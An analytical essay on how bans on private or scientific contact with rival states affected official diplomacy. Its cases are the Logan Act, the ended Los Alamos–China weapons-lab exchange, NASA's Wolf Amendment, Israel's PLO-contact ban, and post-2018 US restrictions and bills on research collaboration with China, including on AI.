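Mostly, though, politicians use the Act to accuse each other. MPR News' *What is the Logan Act, and why does it matter?* (2017) describes it as a means of shaming opponents. In 1976 Senator Barry Goldwater accused Richard Nixon of breaking it by returning to China as a private citizen. Nixon's reputation as a hawk had protected him when he visited in 1972, but by 1976 he no longer had the authority of a president. In 1980 Senator Bob Dole wanted the Act enforced against Ramsey Clark, a former attorney general who had gone to Tehran to try to resolve the hostage crisis.

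In 2018 the target was John Kerry, who as Secretary of State had helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. After leaving office, Kerry met Iran's foreign minister several times while President Trump was moving to abandon the agreement. Trump called this "possibly illegal" diplomacy, and other Republicans cited the Logan Act. Kerry denied coaching the Iranians. Nobody enforces the Act, but Geoffrey Berman, then the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, later wrote that the Justice Department had asked his office to investigate Kerry and that the office had declined to bring charges.

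Kerry's conduct was also closer than most cases to what Congress meant to prohibit in 1799, since he wanted to preserve an agreement that the sitting president rejected. No new nuclear negotiations with Iran followed during Trump's first term, but his decision to leave the agreement is enough to explain that.

Events in 1799 do not fit the obstruction claim well. On 18 February, nineteen days after signing the Logan Act, Adams nominated a new envoy to France, and the negotiations that followed ended the naval war in 1800. Logan's trip was not the main reason for the nomination, because American diplomats in Europe were also reporting that France wanted to settle. But the ban on private diplomacy evidently did not stop Adams from pursuing official talks with France, even though many in his own party were furious about them.

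### What the nuclear laboratories did together

The fullest account of the laboratory exchange is Hecker (2026), *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. Siegfried Hecker ran the Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, from 1986 to 1997 and helped create the exchange. He has an obvious interest in defending it, but he includes much that its critics could use.

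The contact began informally in 1978, when Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, visited Los Alamos. He spent years inviting its scientists to China, and in 1982 he arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. Agnew took some rock samples with his hosts' permission and gave them to Los Alamos to analyse. Five more Americans went to Lop Nur in 1990, and the Chinese knew that three of them worked in intelligence analysis. According to a history published by AFSA, the American diplomats' association, what the visitors learned about the rock and the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the size of Chinese explosions more precisely.

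Hecker went to China twice in 1994. He had seen how the Soviet collapse left nuclear material poorly guarded, and he wanted to know whether China had a similar problem. At a civilian institute in Beijing, he found security practices "lax or non-existent". In October he visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. China tested a nuclear device that week, but nobody told him. Yang had advised him in writing beforehand that he could deal directly with the weapons scientists if he came as a scientist but would have to go through the military authorities if he came as an official, with "no mixing" of the two.

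The State Department approved the exchange between Los Alamos and Chinese weapons scientists in July 1994, but confined it to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and safeguarding nuclear material. Officials from six agencies supervised the scientists. Hecker had hoped for joint work on basic physics, and he complains that Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with the Chinese scientists because of this supervision. The government had therefore restricted the exchange several years before Congress attacked it.

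The remaining contact was practical. The two sides met in workshops from 1996 and began joint projects in 1997, on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, verifying treaties and controlling exports. In June 1998 they spent a week at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing showing Chinese officials how the technologies could work together in one security system. Hecker considers this demonstration the exchange's most important activity.

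### The Cox report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether two American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. An informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan in 1995 with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a modern American submarine warhead.

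The committee completed its classified report in January 1999 and concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. On 6 March the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, but they persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker thinks Lee's security violations were much worse than that single count suggests.

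A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage that spring. It agreed that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and that this had probably speeded up its programme. But the panel thought it more likely that Chinese designers had used the information to guide their own work than to copy American warheads, and it found no effect yet on the weapons China had deployed. It also advised the government to assess the value of contacts between the laboratories. Hecker says Congress and officials ignored this advice.

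Chinese espionage is not evidence that the arms control exchange leaked secrets. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* objects that the Cox committee portrayed the contacts as uncontrolled, although they were strictly controlled from the start. Hecker adds that nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

Hecker believes that China wanted to learn how Americans organise weapons science more than it wanted particular secrets. Chinese visitors studied how the laboratories recruited people and used experiments to check computer models, and China later rebuilt its weapons academy along similar lines. Hecker offers this as a reply to people who attribute China's success to theft. A critic could fairly answer that such learning is more valuable than a stolen blueprint, and that no classification review would catch it. But ending the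 exchange was a poor way to prevent it, since much of the learning happened at American universities.

### Twenty-seven years without the weapons laboratories

Both governments shut down contact. American agencies and members of Congress strongly discouraged it, and China broke off all dealings with the Department of Energy's laboratories.

The Cox report probably kept the laboratory exchange closed, though the timing makes it hard to blame the report alone for the closure. On 7 May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and China suspended its official arms control talks with the United States. The public version of the Cox report came out later that month. The official talks soon recovered. Medeiros (2001) describes American and Chinese officials meeting in Beijing to plan for the 2000 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which produced the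 first consensus document from such a conference since 1985. The bombing disrupted both channels, but only the laboratory exchange stayed closed, so something other than the bombing must have kept it closed.

Hecker's description of the attempts to restart the exchange shows the link more directly. By late 2003 relations were good, and Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, wrote to propose resuming cooperation. In January 2004 Hecker met Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons academy, who favoured this. But Hu said that General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese nuclear weapons research, wanted a new letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries.

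Brooks could get the Bush administration to agree to the word "legal" but not "mutually beneficial", because the Cox report had convinced too many people that only China had gained. He tried several times in 2005 and 2006, then told Hecker that the Chinese would just have to get over it.

Qian had personal reasons for refusing to move. Chinese media had spread the Cox committee's accusations widely, and much of the public believed them. Scientists who considered themselves the founders of China's nuclear deterrent found that even relatives suspected them of copying it. Hu told Hecker that the committee's report had damaged both him and Qian. The American attack also humiliated the people in China whose consent the Americans later needed, whereas theories of backlash mostly concern the effects of attacks on politicians and participants at home.

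This evidence is unusually specific, but it comes from one participant's memory of private conversations. Qian may have set conditions he expected Washington to reject. China also had another partner in Russia, whose weapons institutes had worked with China's weapons academy since about 1993 on science more relevant to weapons than anything the Americans would discuss.

Contact on civilian nuclear matters survived or recovered sooner:

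| Year | Contact |
|---|---|
| 2001 | A commissioner of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission visits China. |
| 2004 | The US energy secretary signs an agreement with China on countering nuclear terrorism. |
| 2005 | Los Alamos leads a new demonstration of nuclear security technology, at the institute that hosted the one in 1998. |
| By 2008 | American laboratories help secure radioactive material at 11 facilities near Olympic venues. |
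| 2016 | A jointly planned nuclear security training centre opens in Beijing. |

Official technical contact took about six years to recover on the civilian side and never recovered between the weapons laboratories. Barack Obama said in 2008 that he supported resuming the exchange, but his administration would not put Qian's conditions in writing either. Hecker's Chinese counterparts had instructions not even to use the phrase "lab-to-lab". The physicist Hui Zhang was still proposing in 2014 that the two sides start again with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

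Hecker argues that the lost contacts could have laid a foundation for better official talks on arms control. That may be so, but nuclear talks between the United States and China have faced other obstacles. China has long refused to discuss limits on its arsenal, which is much smaller than the American one. It suspended arms control talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

### What the National Academies kept alive

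The US National Academy of Sciences ran its own dialogue with Chinese nuclear experts through its Committee on International Security and Arms Control. The Chinese participants belonged to the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, which included people from the weapons academy. After 1999 the weapons academy would not deal with Los Alamos, but it kept sending people to these meetings. It also continued to meet with John Lewis, a Stanford political scientist who had written a history of the Chinese bomb.

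These contacts mattered most for keeping people in touch. Hecker got back to Beijing in 2004 through Lewis, who had invited him on a trip to North Korea. After moving to Stanford in 2005, Hecker could work with Hu and his colleagues as an academic, which he had not managed to do as a laboratory scientist. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) summarises the Stanford programme from 2014 to 2020. The programme's workshops covered nuclear terrorism and ways of tracing smuggled nuclear material, and analysts from the institute that models Chinese warheads took part.

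The Academies' dialogue also produced a joint glossary of nuclear security terms that officials could use, which the American and Chinese groups published in both languages in 2008. This is a modest result for twenty years of meetings, but negotiators can waste a lot of time if they mean different things by "deterrence" or "strategic stability".

None of this reopened the official laboratory channel. Hecker cites a 2020 review by Brad Roberts of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which concluded that Track 1.5 talks with China had improved each side's understanding of the other but had not led to lasting policy changes. Private dialogue kept the experts in touch for years, but it could not provide the one sentence General Qian wanted, because only an American official could sign it.

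### The Wolf Amendment

Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican and longstanding critic of China's human rights record, chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In April 2011 he had a clause inserted into their spending bill. It barred both agencies from spending federal money on any policy, programme or contract "to participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or with a Chinese-owned company, unless a later law specifically allowed it. The clause also barred NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors.

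The White House science office met Chinese officials three weeks later anyway. Armstrong (2011) describes the meetings in *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, written for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Between 6 and 10 May, the office's director, John Holdren, met China's science minister, spoke at two official dialogues and hosted a dinner. The meetings were partly meant to persuade China to drop rules that discriminated against foreign companies, a goal Wolf would presumably have supported. The office estimated the cost at about $3,500, including the time of nine employees. Wolf wrote to the GAO the day after the meetings ended.

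The Justice Department's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of the Office of Science and Technology* (2011) concluded that the president alone decides who speaks for the United States abroad, on what subjects and when. It held that Congress could not remove that power through budget conditions, so Holdren's office could continue the engagement whenever it was acting as the president's agent. The GAO replied in October that only a court could declare the ban unconstitutional. It applied the law as written and found that the office had violated the ban, as well as the Antideficiency Act, which it broke by spending money that Congress had not made available.

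Holdren kept to the Justice Department's advice. At a hearing that November, Wolf replied that "following the law is not voluntary for administration officials", SpaceNews reported.

Wolf could still retaliate through the budget. According to Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP*, a House committee voted to give the office $3 million, less than half of the $6.6 million it had received in 2011. Congress settled on $4.5 million. The $2.1 million cut was 600 times the cost of the meetings. Official contact continued, but other agencies could see that they might lose funding if they defied the chairman.

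NASA was more timid, and officials afraid of Congressman Wolf applied his ban more strictly than he said he wanted. In the autumn of 2013, organisers of a conference at its Ames Research Center in California, on planets found by the Kepler space telescope, turned away applicants because they were Chinese citizens, including some who worked at American universities. Several leading American astronomers said they would stay away in protest. Wolf then wrote to NASA that his law restricted bilateral dealings with the Chinese government and Chinese companies, and did not cover individuals at an international conference. NASA reversed the decision. Wolf had contributed to the confusion by pressing NASA that year to tighten security over foreign visitors.

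The State Department, which the amendment did not mention, restarted official talks on space with China. Their Civil Space Dialogue first met in Beijing in September 2015, more than four years after the ban, and had met three times by the end of 2017. NASA officials could attend because later versions of the amendment allowed contact if the agency certified to Congress that it would not give away sensitive technology. Topics included space debris and avoiding satellite collisions. The talks did not lead to joint missions like those NASA had flown with Russia.

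The ban is still in force because Congress renews it in NASA's annual budget. The Washington Examiner's *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026) and the House Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026) both call for stricter enforcement. The latter objects to NASA-supported research involving institutions connected to China's defense industry. The ban led NASA to turn away conference guests, but it has not stopped the joint research that most worries its supporters.

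Other agencies may soon face a similar rule, on top of the bills to limit research ties that Congress has considered since 2018. *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), in which the Chinese state newspaper Global Times summarises a Washington Post report, says that a proposed White House budget rule would in effect extend the ban to everyone who receives federal science funding. The rule was due to take effect in December 2026.

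### Israel's ban on meeting the PLO

In August 1986 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, made meeting PLO officials a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. The law exempted some encounters, such as academic conferences. Israeli prosecutors, unlike American ones, enforced their law. Abie Nathan, a peace campaigner who ran a radio station from a ship, openly met the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat. Courts sent him to prison in 1989 and 1991, and he served several months each time.

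The ban still allowed some official negotiation with Palestinians. From October 1991, after a peace conference in Madrid, Israel negotiated with Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza who formed a joint delegation with Jordan. Everyone involved knew that these delegates took instructions from the PLO leadership in Tunis, so Israel was negotiating indirectly with the PLO. The talks made little progress.

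The Labor Party won the election of June 1992 and moved to repeal the ban. The ban was still in force on 4 December, when the Israeli historian Yair Hirschfeld met Ahmed Qurei, a senior PLO official, in London. Nathan had gone to prison for similar contact little more than a year earlier. Terje Rød-Larsen, who ran a Norwegian research institute, had encouraged the meeting. Israel's deputy foreign minister, Yossi Beilin, who was close to Hirschfeld, learned of it and let the contact continue.

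The Knesset repealed the ban on 19 January 1993. The following day, Hirschfeld and another Israeli academic, Ron Pundak, began talks with Qurei near Oslo. For four months Israel could have disowned the talks. In May the government sent Uri Savir, the most senior civil servant in its foreign ministry, which made the talks official. The two sides signed the first Oslo agreement in September.

Peace talks began within a day of the repeal of Israel's six-year ban on contact with the PLO, but the change of government seems to explain the timing better than the repeal does. Hirschfeld had already met the PLO while the ban was in force. Yitzhak Shamir's government, which held office until 1992, did not want to deal with the PLO and would probably not have done so even if the law had allowed it. The new government wanted talks, so it lifted the ban and tolerated the meetings. The ban probably did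 more harm to preparation for talks than to the talks themselves, because it gave Israelis who might have built contacts with the PLO in the late 1980s a good reason not to.

The Oslo talks give better support to the claim that unofficial contact can prepare the way for official negotiations. Private citizens tested whether a deal was possible and gave officials a draft they could take over. Secrecy protected the talks while they lasted but did nothing to prepare the Israeli public, which was bitterly divided over the result.

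### Why one channel stayed closed

| Case | Did official contact follow? | Delay | Agenda | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logan Act | Yes, with France | 19 days to the naming of an envoy | Broad | Yes, until a settlement in 1800 |
| Laboratory exchange | Yes with civilian institutes, no with weapons institutes | About 6 years | Narrowed to nuclear security | Civilian work continued into the 2010s |
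| Wolf Amendment | Yes | 3 weeks for the science office, over 4 years for space talks | Narrow on space | Three rounds of space talks by the end of 2017 |
| Israeli ban | Yes, with the PLO | Over 6 years, but 4 months after repeal | Broad | Agreement in 1993, breakdown from 2000 |

The severity of a legal ban does not predict how long official contact was delayed. Israel imprisoned people for contact with the PLO, yet its government was dealing with the PLO within months of deciding it wanted to. The laboratory exchange suffered the most lasting damage, although no law had banned it by name.

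Whether one government could undo the damage by itself mattered more. Adams could appoint an envoy, Holdren could rely on the president's powers, and the Knesset could repeal its own law. But resuming the laboratory exchange required Chinese consent, and the Chinese asked for a statement that would have contradicted a congressional report. Any American official who signed it would have risked the same accusation that had ended the exchange.

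Whether contact continued also depended on whether anyone else could take over the work. Wolf's clause named particular agencies and covered only bilateral contact, so the State Department could still discuss space with China, and scientists could still meet at international conferences. Civilian institutes could take over much of the work on guarding nuclear material. But only the weapons laboratories knew enough to discuss warhead safety, and their staff needed permission to do so. Hecker's colleagues had reason to think that Chinese warheads of the early 1990s were not designed to prevent a nuclear explosion if the high explosive went off by accident. American and Chinese weapons designers had only begun to discuss such dangers when the exchange ended.

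The leader's commitment also mattered. Adams wanted to avoid a wider war, and Israel's new government had promised progress on peace. George W. Bush and Obama valued the laboratory exchange, but not enough to fight Congress over it. Leaders in that position are the most likely to change a decision when attacked.

The American cases also suggest that official talks are the hardest kind of contact for Congress to stop. The Justice Department's 2011 reasoning covers anyone the president sends to negotiate, but not a university scientist or a laboratory employee whose superiors have decided that a trip is not worth the trouble. Bans are therefore more likely to deprive official talks of experts than to stop the talks.

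## Congressional pressure on contacts with China since 2018 and its measured effects

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft on China's behalf. Prosecutors soon charged professors with leaving Chinese jobs and grants off federal forms. By August 2026 a congressional committee was inviting students to report laboratories that had preferred a Chinese applicant. Economists and sociologists have measured how scientists reacted to the early years of this campaign. Their studies are the best quantitative evidence of a chilling effect on contact with a rival state.

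### From spies to ordinary contact

Congress turned its attention to universities a few months before the Justice Department did. Defense One's *Congress Wrestles with Foreign Infiltration of US Universities* (2018) describes a clause in that year's House defense bill to counter Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean efforts to recruit talent on American campuses.

MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the China Initiative by December 2021. Nineteen of them included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, while 23 were about "research integrity", which usually meant undisclosed ties to China. Almost nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage.

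The research cases had mixed results. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer in Tennessee whom prosecutors had accused of hiding from NASA a post at a Chinese university. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, and the Justice Department ended the China Initiative a month later. Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security division, said he had found no bias in the prosecutions but that grouping them under that name had created a harmful perception of bias.

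The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, ran a quieter inquiry that led to more job losses. From 2018 it wrote to universities about scientists who seemed to have undeclared foreign ties. *Science* reported that by early 2023 NIH had asked about 246 people, 103 of whom had lost their jobs. The universities found nothing to support NIH's suspicions in only 14 cases, so most of these scientists had probably broken some rule. However, many universities had encouraged links with China and had been relaxed about the paperwork.

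The House of Representatives created its Select Committee on China in January 2023, by 365 votes to 65. The committee can hold hearings and issue subpoenas but cannot send bills to the House floor, so it works largely through letters and reports. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, has chaired it since 2024.

Moolenaar's letters have concerned increasingly ordinary kinds of contact. In March 2025 he asked six universities about their Chinese students and their faculty's ties to China. He called the student visa system "a Trojan horse for Beijing" (The Star, *US House chair asks American universities to reveal info*, 2025). That July the committee's leaders urged seven universities to leave a Chinese government scholarship programme, which they called a "nefarious mechanism" for stealing technology (WHYY, *Republicans urge U.S. universities to cut ties with Chinese-backed scholarship program*).

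Three House committee chairmen extended the campaign to student clubs in March 2026, when they asked the State Department to treat the Chinese Students and Scholars Association as a foreign mission (Moolenaar, Mast and Walberg, 2026). According to the House Select Committee on China, the association's chapters would then have to notify the department before meeting universities or local governments and get approval for public events. This is one of the few demands in the campaign that concern meetings rather than research or money.

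The committee also opened an email address in April 2026 for tips about joint research with Chinese defense institutions, followed in August by its appeal to students and academics who thought they had lost opportunities to Chinese applicants. *Some lawmakers shooting US in the foot by recruiting informants, excluding researchers* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, called this recruiting "McCarthyist informants". Beijing can use American attacks on contact with China as propaganda, and critics fear it will use the contacts themselves in the same way.

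The executive branch has used enforcement power that the committee's letters lack. In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign partnerships or risk losing federal research money. They included Harvard, MIT, Cornell and Johns Hopkins, according to Physics World. The universities had about two weeks to review their ties with 130 institutions that the Pentagon considers security threats, 88 of them in mainland China, as Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* reported. In October the House Select Committee on China welcomed the resulting end of more than 80 collaborations.

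That averages fewer than three per university, so the audits did not cut these universities off from China. But the total counts only ties that universities formally ended, not any that professors quietly let lapse or decided not to start.

### The committee's evidence of harm

The House Select Committee on China has documented cases that should worry people who favour contact. Its report on NASA describes a University of Delaware professor who worked on a NASA grant while holding a post at a Chinese university, belonging to a Chinese talent programme and receiving Chinese state research funds. The University of Delaware had not disclosed any of this, and it settled with the Justice Department in December 2024. The committee says the professor was also the scientific lead for a Chinese radar satellite that can image the ground through cloud.

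According to the same report, a researcher on another NASA award held a position at a centre belonging to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the weapons academy whose exchange with Los Alamos ended in 1999.

The committee found more than 2,000 papers over ten years that acknowledged NASA's support or data and appeared to have Chinese co-authors. It acknowledges in a footnote that some of them only used data that NASA publishes for everyone, and it puts the number of actual and possible violations in the hundreds. The committee worries that the Americans may have passed on know-how while writing the joint papers, which are themselves public. That is plausible, but the number of papers doesn't show how often it happened.

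Members of Congress often cite broader figures too. The Congressional Record (2025) has one House speaker quoting a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that found 224 reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. That is about ten a year, and nearly half of them were cyber-espionage, which a ban on joint research would not prevent. (Reported cases are presumably a fraction of the real total.)

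Moolenaar sometimes overstates a case. In the House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI*, he describes five Chinese nationals "caught outside Camp Grayling", a Michigan military base, with "sophisticated surveillance equipment". They were students on a joint programme between the University of Michigan and a university in Shanghai. Federal prosecutors charged them with lying to investigators and conspiring to delete photographs, not with espionage. The University of Michigan ended the partnership.

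Critics of the campaign mostly accept that some of the danger is real. John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, told a committee hearing in June 2026, "We should use a scalpel, not a sledgehammer." Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reports that a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency had just told the hearing that China's campaign of theft "blends" academic collaboration with cyber-espionage and human spies.

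Universities say the existing disclosure rules already work. The Delaware case can support either side, because investigators caught the professor, but only after NASA had paid for the research. In October 2026 the House Select Committee on China released over 700 pages of investigators' records from the National Science Foundation to show that such failures were common and sometimes lasted for years. The committee's *How to Stop China’s Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026) uses these records to argue that universities cannot police themselves. However, the records come from cases that investigators had chosen to pursue, so they cannot show what share of all collaborations involved such failures.

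Joint research also benefits Americans. BioCentury's *House passes bill that would end most U.S.-China academic research collaborations* (2025) cites a study by the US National Cancer Institute and Chinese universities that used 8,575 tumours to look for new targets for cancer treatment. Anyone deciding on a ban has to weigh the harm from contact against the harm the ban would do, but the committee considers only the harm from contact.

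### The science and technology agreement

The United States and China signed an agreement on scientific cooperation in January 1979, within weeks of establishing diplomatic relations, and usually renewed it every five years. The agreement gave government agencies on both sides a legal framework for joint work on subjects such as influenza, air pollution and earthquakes, but provided no funding.

The US-China science and technology agreement was due to expire in August 2023. That June, Mike Gallagher, the first chairman of the House select committee on China, and nine other House Republicans wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken asking him not to renew it. Their main example of the agreement's risks was a joint project in which the two countries' weather agencies launched instrument-carrying balloons, a few years before a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States. "The United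 States must stop fueling its own destruction," they wrote. The Stanford physicists Steven Kivelson and Peter Michelson organised an open letter supporting renewal, which more than 1,000 academics signed.

The Biden administration extended the agreement twice, for six months each time, while it negotiated changes. The second extension expired in August 2024 with no new text in place. The two governments signed one on 13 December 2024, backdated to August and valid for five years. Earlier that month, Moolenaar and other Republicans had urged Blinken to leave the matter to the incoming Trump administration.

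The new agreement covers only basic research between government agencies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. It adds rules on sharing data and protecting researchers, and a way to end the agreement if China breaks them. It is narrower than the old agreement and was delayed by nearly 16 months, though critics had wanted no agreement at all. American and Chinese agencies that wanted to study AI accidents together would have to negotiate a separate agreement.

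The letter was probably not the only reason for this. The Biden administration had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022 and had its own reasons to keep AI out of the deal. American officials also complained that China had been withholding data, and they would have wanted to fix that even without pressure from Congress. But they were negotiating with Beijing while Republicans threatened to denounce any deal, and a narrow text was easier to defend. Putnam's model predicts this outcome when opponents shrink the range of acceptable deals without eliminating it.

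The case also shows that existing cooperation is much easier to defend than new cooperation. Officials could point to its 45-year history, and ending it would have been a visible diplomatic act. A first round of AI talks would have no history to cite, and a president can avoid it by doing nothing.

### The main bills, and whether they reach dialogue

Members of Congress have proposed several laws against scientific contact with China. None of the three below had passed by early December 2026.

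| Bill | Main effect | Fate | Would it cover a policy dialogue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decoupling bill (January 2025) | Bans most AI trade and joint AI research with China | Stuck in a Senate committee | Not by name, but it could cover joint studies and unpublished methods |
| SAFE Research Act (2025) | Denies federal grants to scientists with "hostile" affiliations | Passed the House, then dropped | Partly, through rules on travel, conferences and sharing expertise |
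| SIRA Act (May 2026) | Bars the use of federal grants for work with listed entities | Referred to a House committee | Only if a research grant pays for it |

The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would ban imports and exports of AI technology and intellectual property between the United States and China. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the bill days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. The bill defines a Chinese "entity of concern" to include every university, research institute and government body in China. It would make most joint research with these entities unlawful, according to PolicySoup's *S. 321 (119th) Bill Overview*.

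The bill does not mention dialogue, but its definitions are wide enough to cover some of what happens in one. "Research" includes any "systematic study directed toward fuller scientific knowledge or understanding". A conversation about AI risk would probably not qualify, but a joint report with Tsinghua University on how to test AI systems for dangerous abilities easily could. The export ban also covers trade secrets, so an engineer who explained an unpublished safety technique to a Chinese colleague might be exporting it. The bill borrows from an export law with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, object that the bill would damage American AI more than Chinese AI.

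Moolenaar's SAFE Research Act got much further in Congress. The House passed it in September 2025 as part of its annual defense bill. The act would have barred scientists from federal research grants for five years after ending an "affiliation" with a "hostile foreign entity", unless they ended it within 90 days of the law taking effect. Zhang (2025) reported in *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with ‘Hostile’ Foreign Ties* that associations of research universities protested at the "enormously broad definitions". The final defense bill, which President Trump signed that December, left the act out. McKenzie (2025) records in *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science* that negotiators kept for one more year a milder rule that discourages the Pentagon from funding basic research with certain Chinese and Russian institutions.

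The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025) came closest to regulating dialogue. It would have required grant applicants to list five years of travel to China and of conferences with Chinese organisations, and allowed agencies to weigh these when awarding money. A scientist could have attended a lawful meeting in Beijing and later lost a grant because of it, without learning why.

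Another clause would have required scientists, for five years after a grant ended, to get written permission from a senior official before sharing unpublished results or "expertise" related to the grant with a hostile entity. They would also have had to mention the request in any later application. Participants in Track II dialogues mainly share expertise, so an AI professor with a government grant would have had to ask permission before talking in any depth to some Chinese counterparts.

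The number of counterparts that would have counted as hostile is hard to estimate. The definition covered organisations on a dozen government lists, and any organisation under Chinese government influence that supports military modernisation or tries to influence foreign political or academic institutions through "undeclared" activity. Officials could apply these broader criteria to many of the Chinese think tanks that attend dialogues, or to almost none, depending on how broadly they read them. University lawyers would have to guess which reading officials would adopt.

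These provisions would have applied only to people seeking federal grants for university science and engineering. A retired general or a think-tank analyst could still have gone to Beijing without telling anyone. The act would therefore have made working scientists the riskiest people to invite to a dialogue about AI.

Moolenaar's next bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), or SIRA Act, was narrower. It covers only activity conducted as part of a federally funded award, replaces the vague definition of hostile entities with named government lists, and drops the travel and conference disclosures. *Proposed SIRA Act May Signal Expanded Restrictions on Foreign Research Collaborations* (2026), by the law firm Choate, still describes the bill as sweeping, because "research collaboration" would include routine work such as sharing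 data.

Lobbying by universities may explain the retreat, or lawmakers may simply have wanted to pass something. The SIRA Act matters less than it would have a year earlier, because the Pentagon has begun enforcing similar limits without it and the White House's proposed extension of NASA's ban would go further. Moolenaar was still asking Congress to pass the act in October 2026. In a press release from the House Select Committee on China the following month, he argued that his committee should continue. The new House must decide whether to renew it.

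### What researchers have measured

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analysed a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, as the China Initiative was ending.

Of the academic researchers surveyed, 72 per cent did not feel safe in that role, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now avoided applying for them, and most of them feared legal liability for mistakes on the forms. Yet 89 per cent of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

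These percentages may be too high. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which ran the survey, was campaigning against the China Initiative and later opposed the SAFE Research Act. It did not draw a random sample, and frightened scientists had more reason to reply. The survey also had no earlier round, so it cannot show how much of the fear was new. Xie and colleagues partly fill this gap with publication records, which show growing numbers of Chinese-born scientists changing their address from an American institution to a Chinese one. But that trend began before 2018, and China was by then offering excellent salaries and laboratories.

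In an earlier survey, from 2021, Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li of the University of Arizona worked with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, to question nearly 2,000 scientists at leading American universities. The survey included scientists who were not of Chinese descent for comparison. Among those whose recent research involved China, about half of the scientists of Chinese descent feared US government surveillance, against 12 per cent of the others. The difference in behaviour was smaller. About a fifth of the Chinese-descent scientists who had worked with China said they had ended a collaboration early, compared with 12 per cent of the others.

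In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), Jia, Roberts and colleagues followed the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared scientists who had worked with colleagues in China before the NIH inquiry with those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. To estimate the effect, they subtracted the second group's change in output from the first group's. To use invented numbers, if the China group went from 4.0 papers a year to 3.9 while the other group went from 4.0 to 4.1, the estimated effect would be (3.9 − 4.0) − (4.1 − 4.0), or a loss of 0.2 papers a year.

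Jia and colleagues found that the China group's output fell relative to the other group's, especially when they gave more weight to influential papers. Since NIH had asked about only 246 people, most of the difference across such a large sample must come from scientists whom nobody had accused.

The pandemic may inflate the estimate without explaining all of it. China closed its borders in early 2020, which would have hurt scientists with Chinese partners more than those with partners in, say, Germany. But the decline was larger in fields that had relied more on NIH money, and the effect of a closed border should not depend on who funded the research.

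*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) examines student movements from 2016 to 2019. It finds that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American PhD programme, and those who came became 4 per cent less likely to stay. Hostility also appears to have cut the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2 to 6 per cent. Chinese scientists began citing American work much less, while Americans cited Chinese work as often as before.

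The pressure also changed behaviour in China. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, found that Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans turned to other co-authors after the China Initiative began, and that the average quality of their papers fell. Americans who later want to resume contact may find that their Chinese counterparts are working with other partners.

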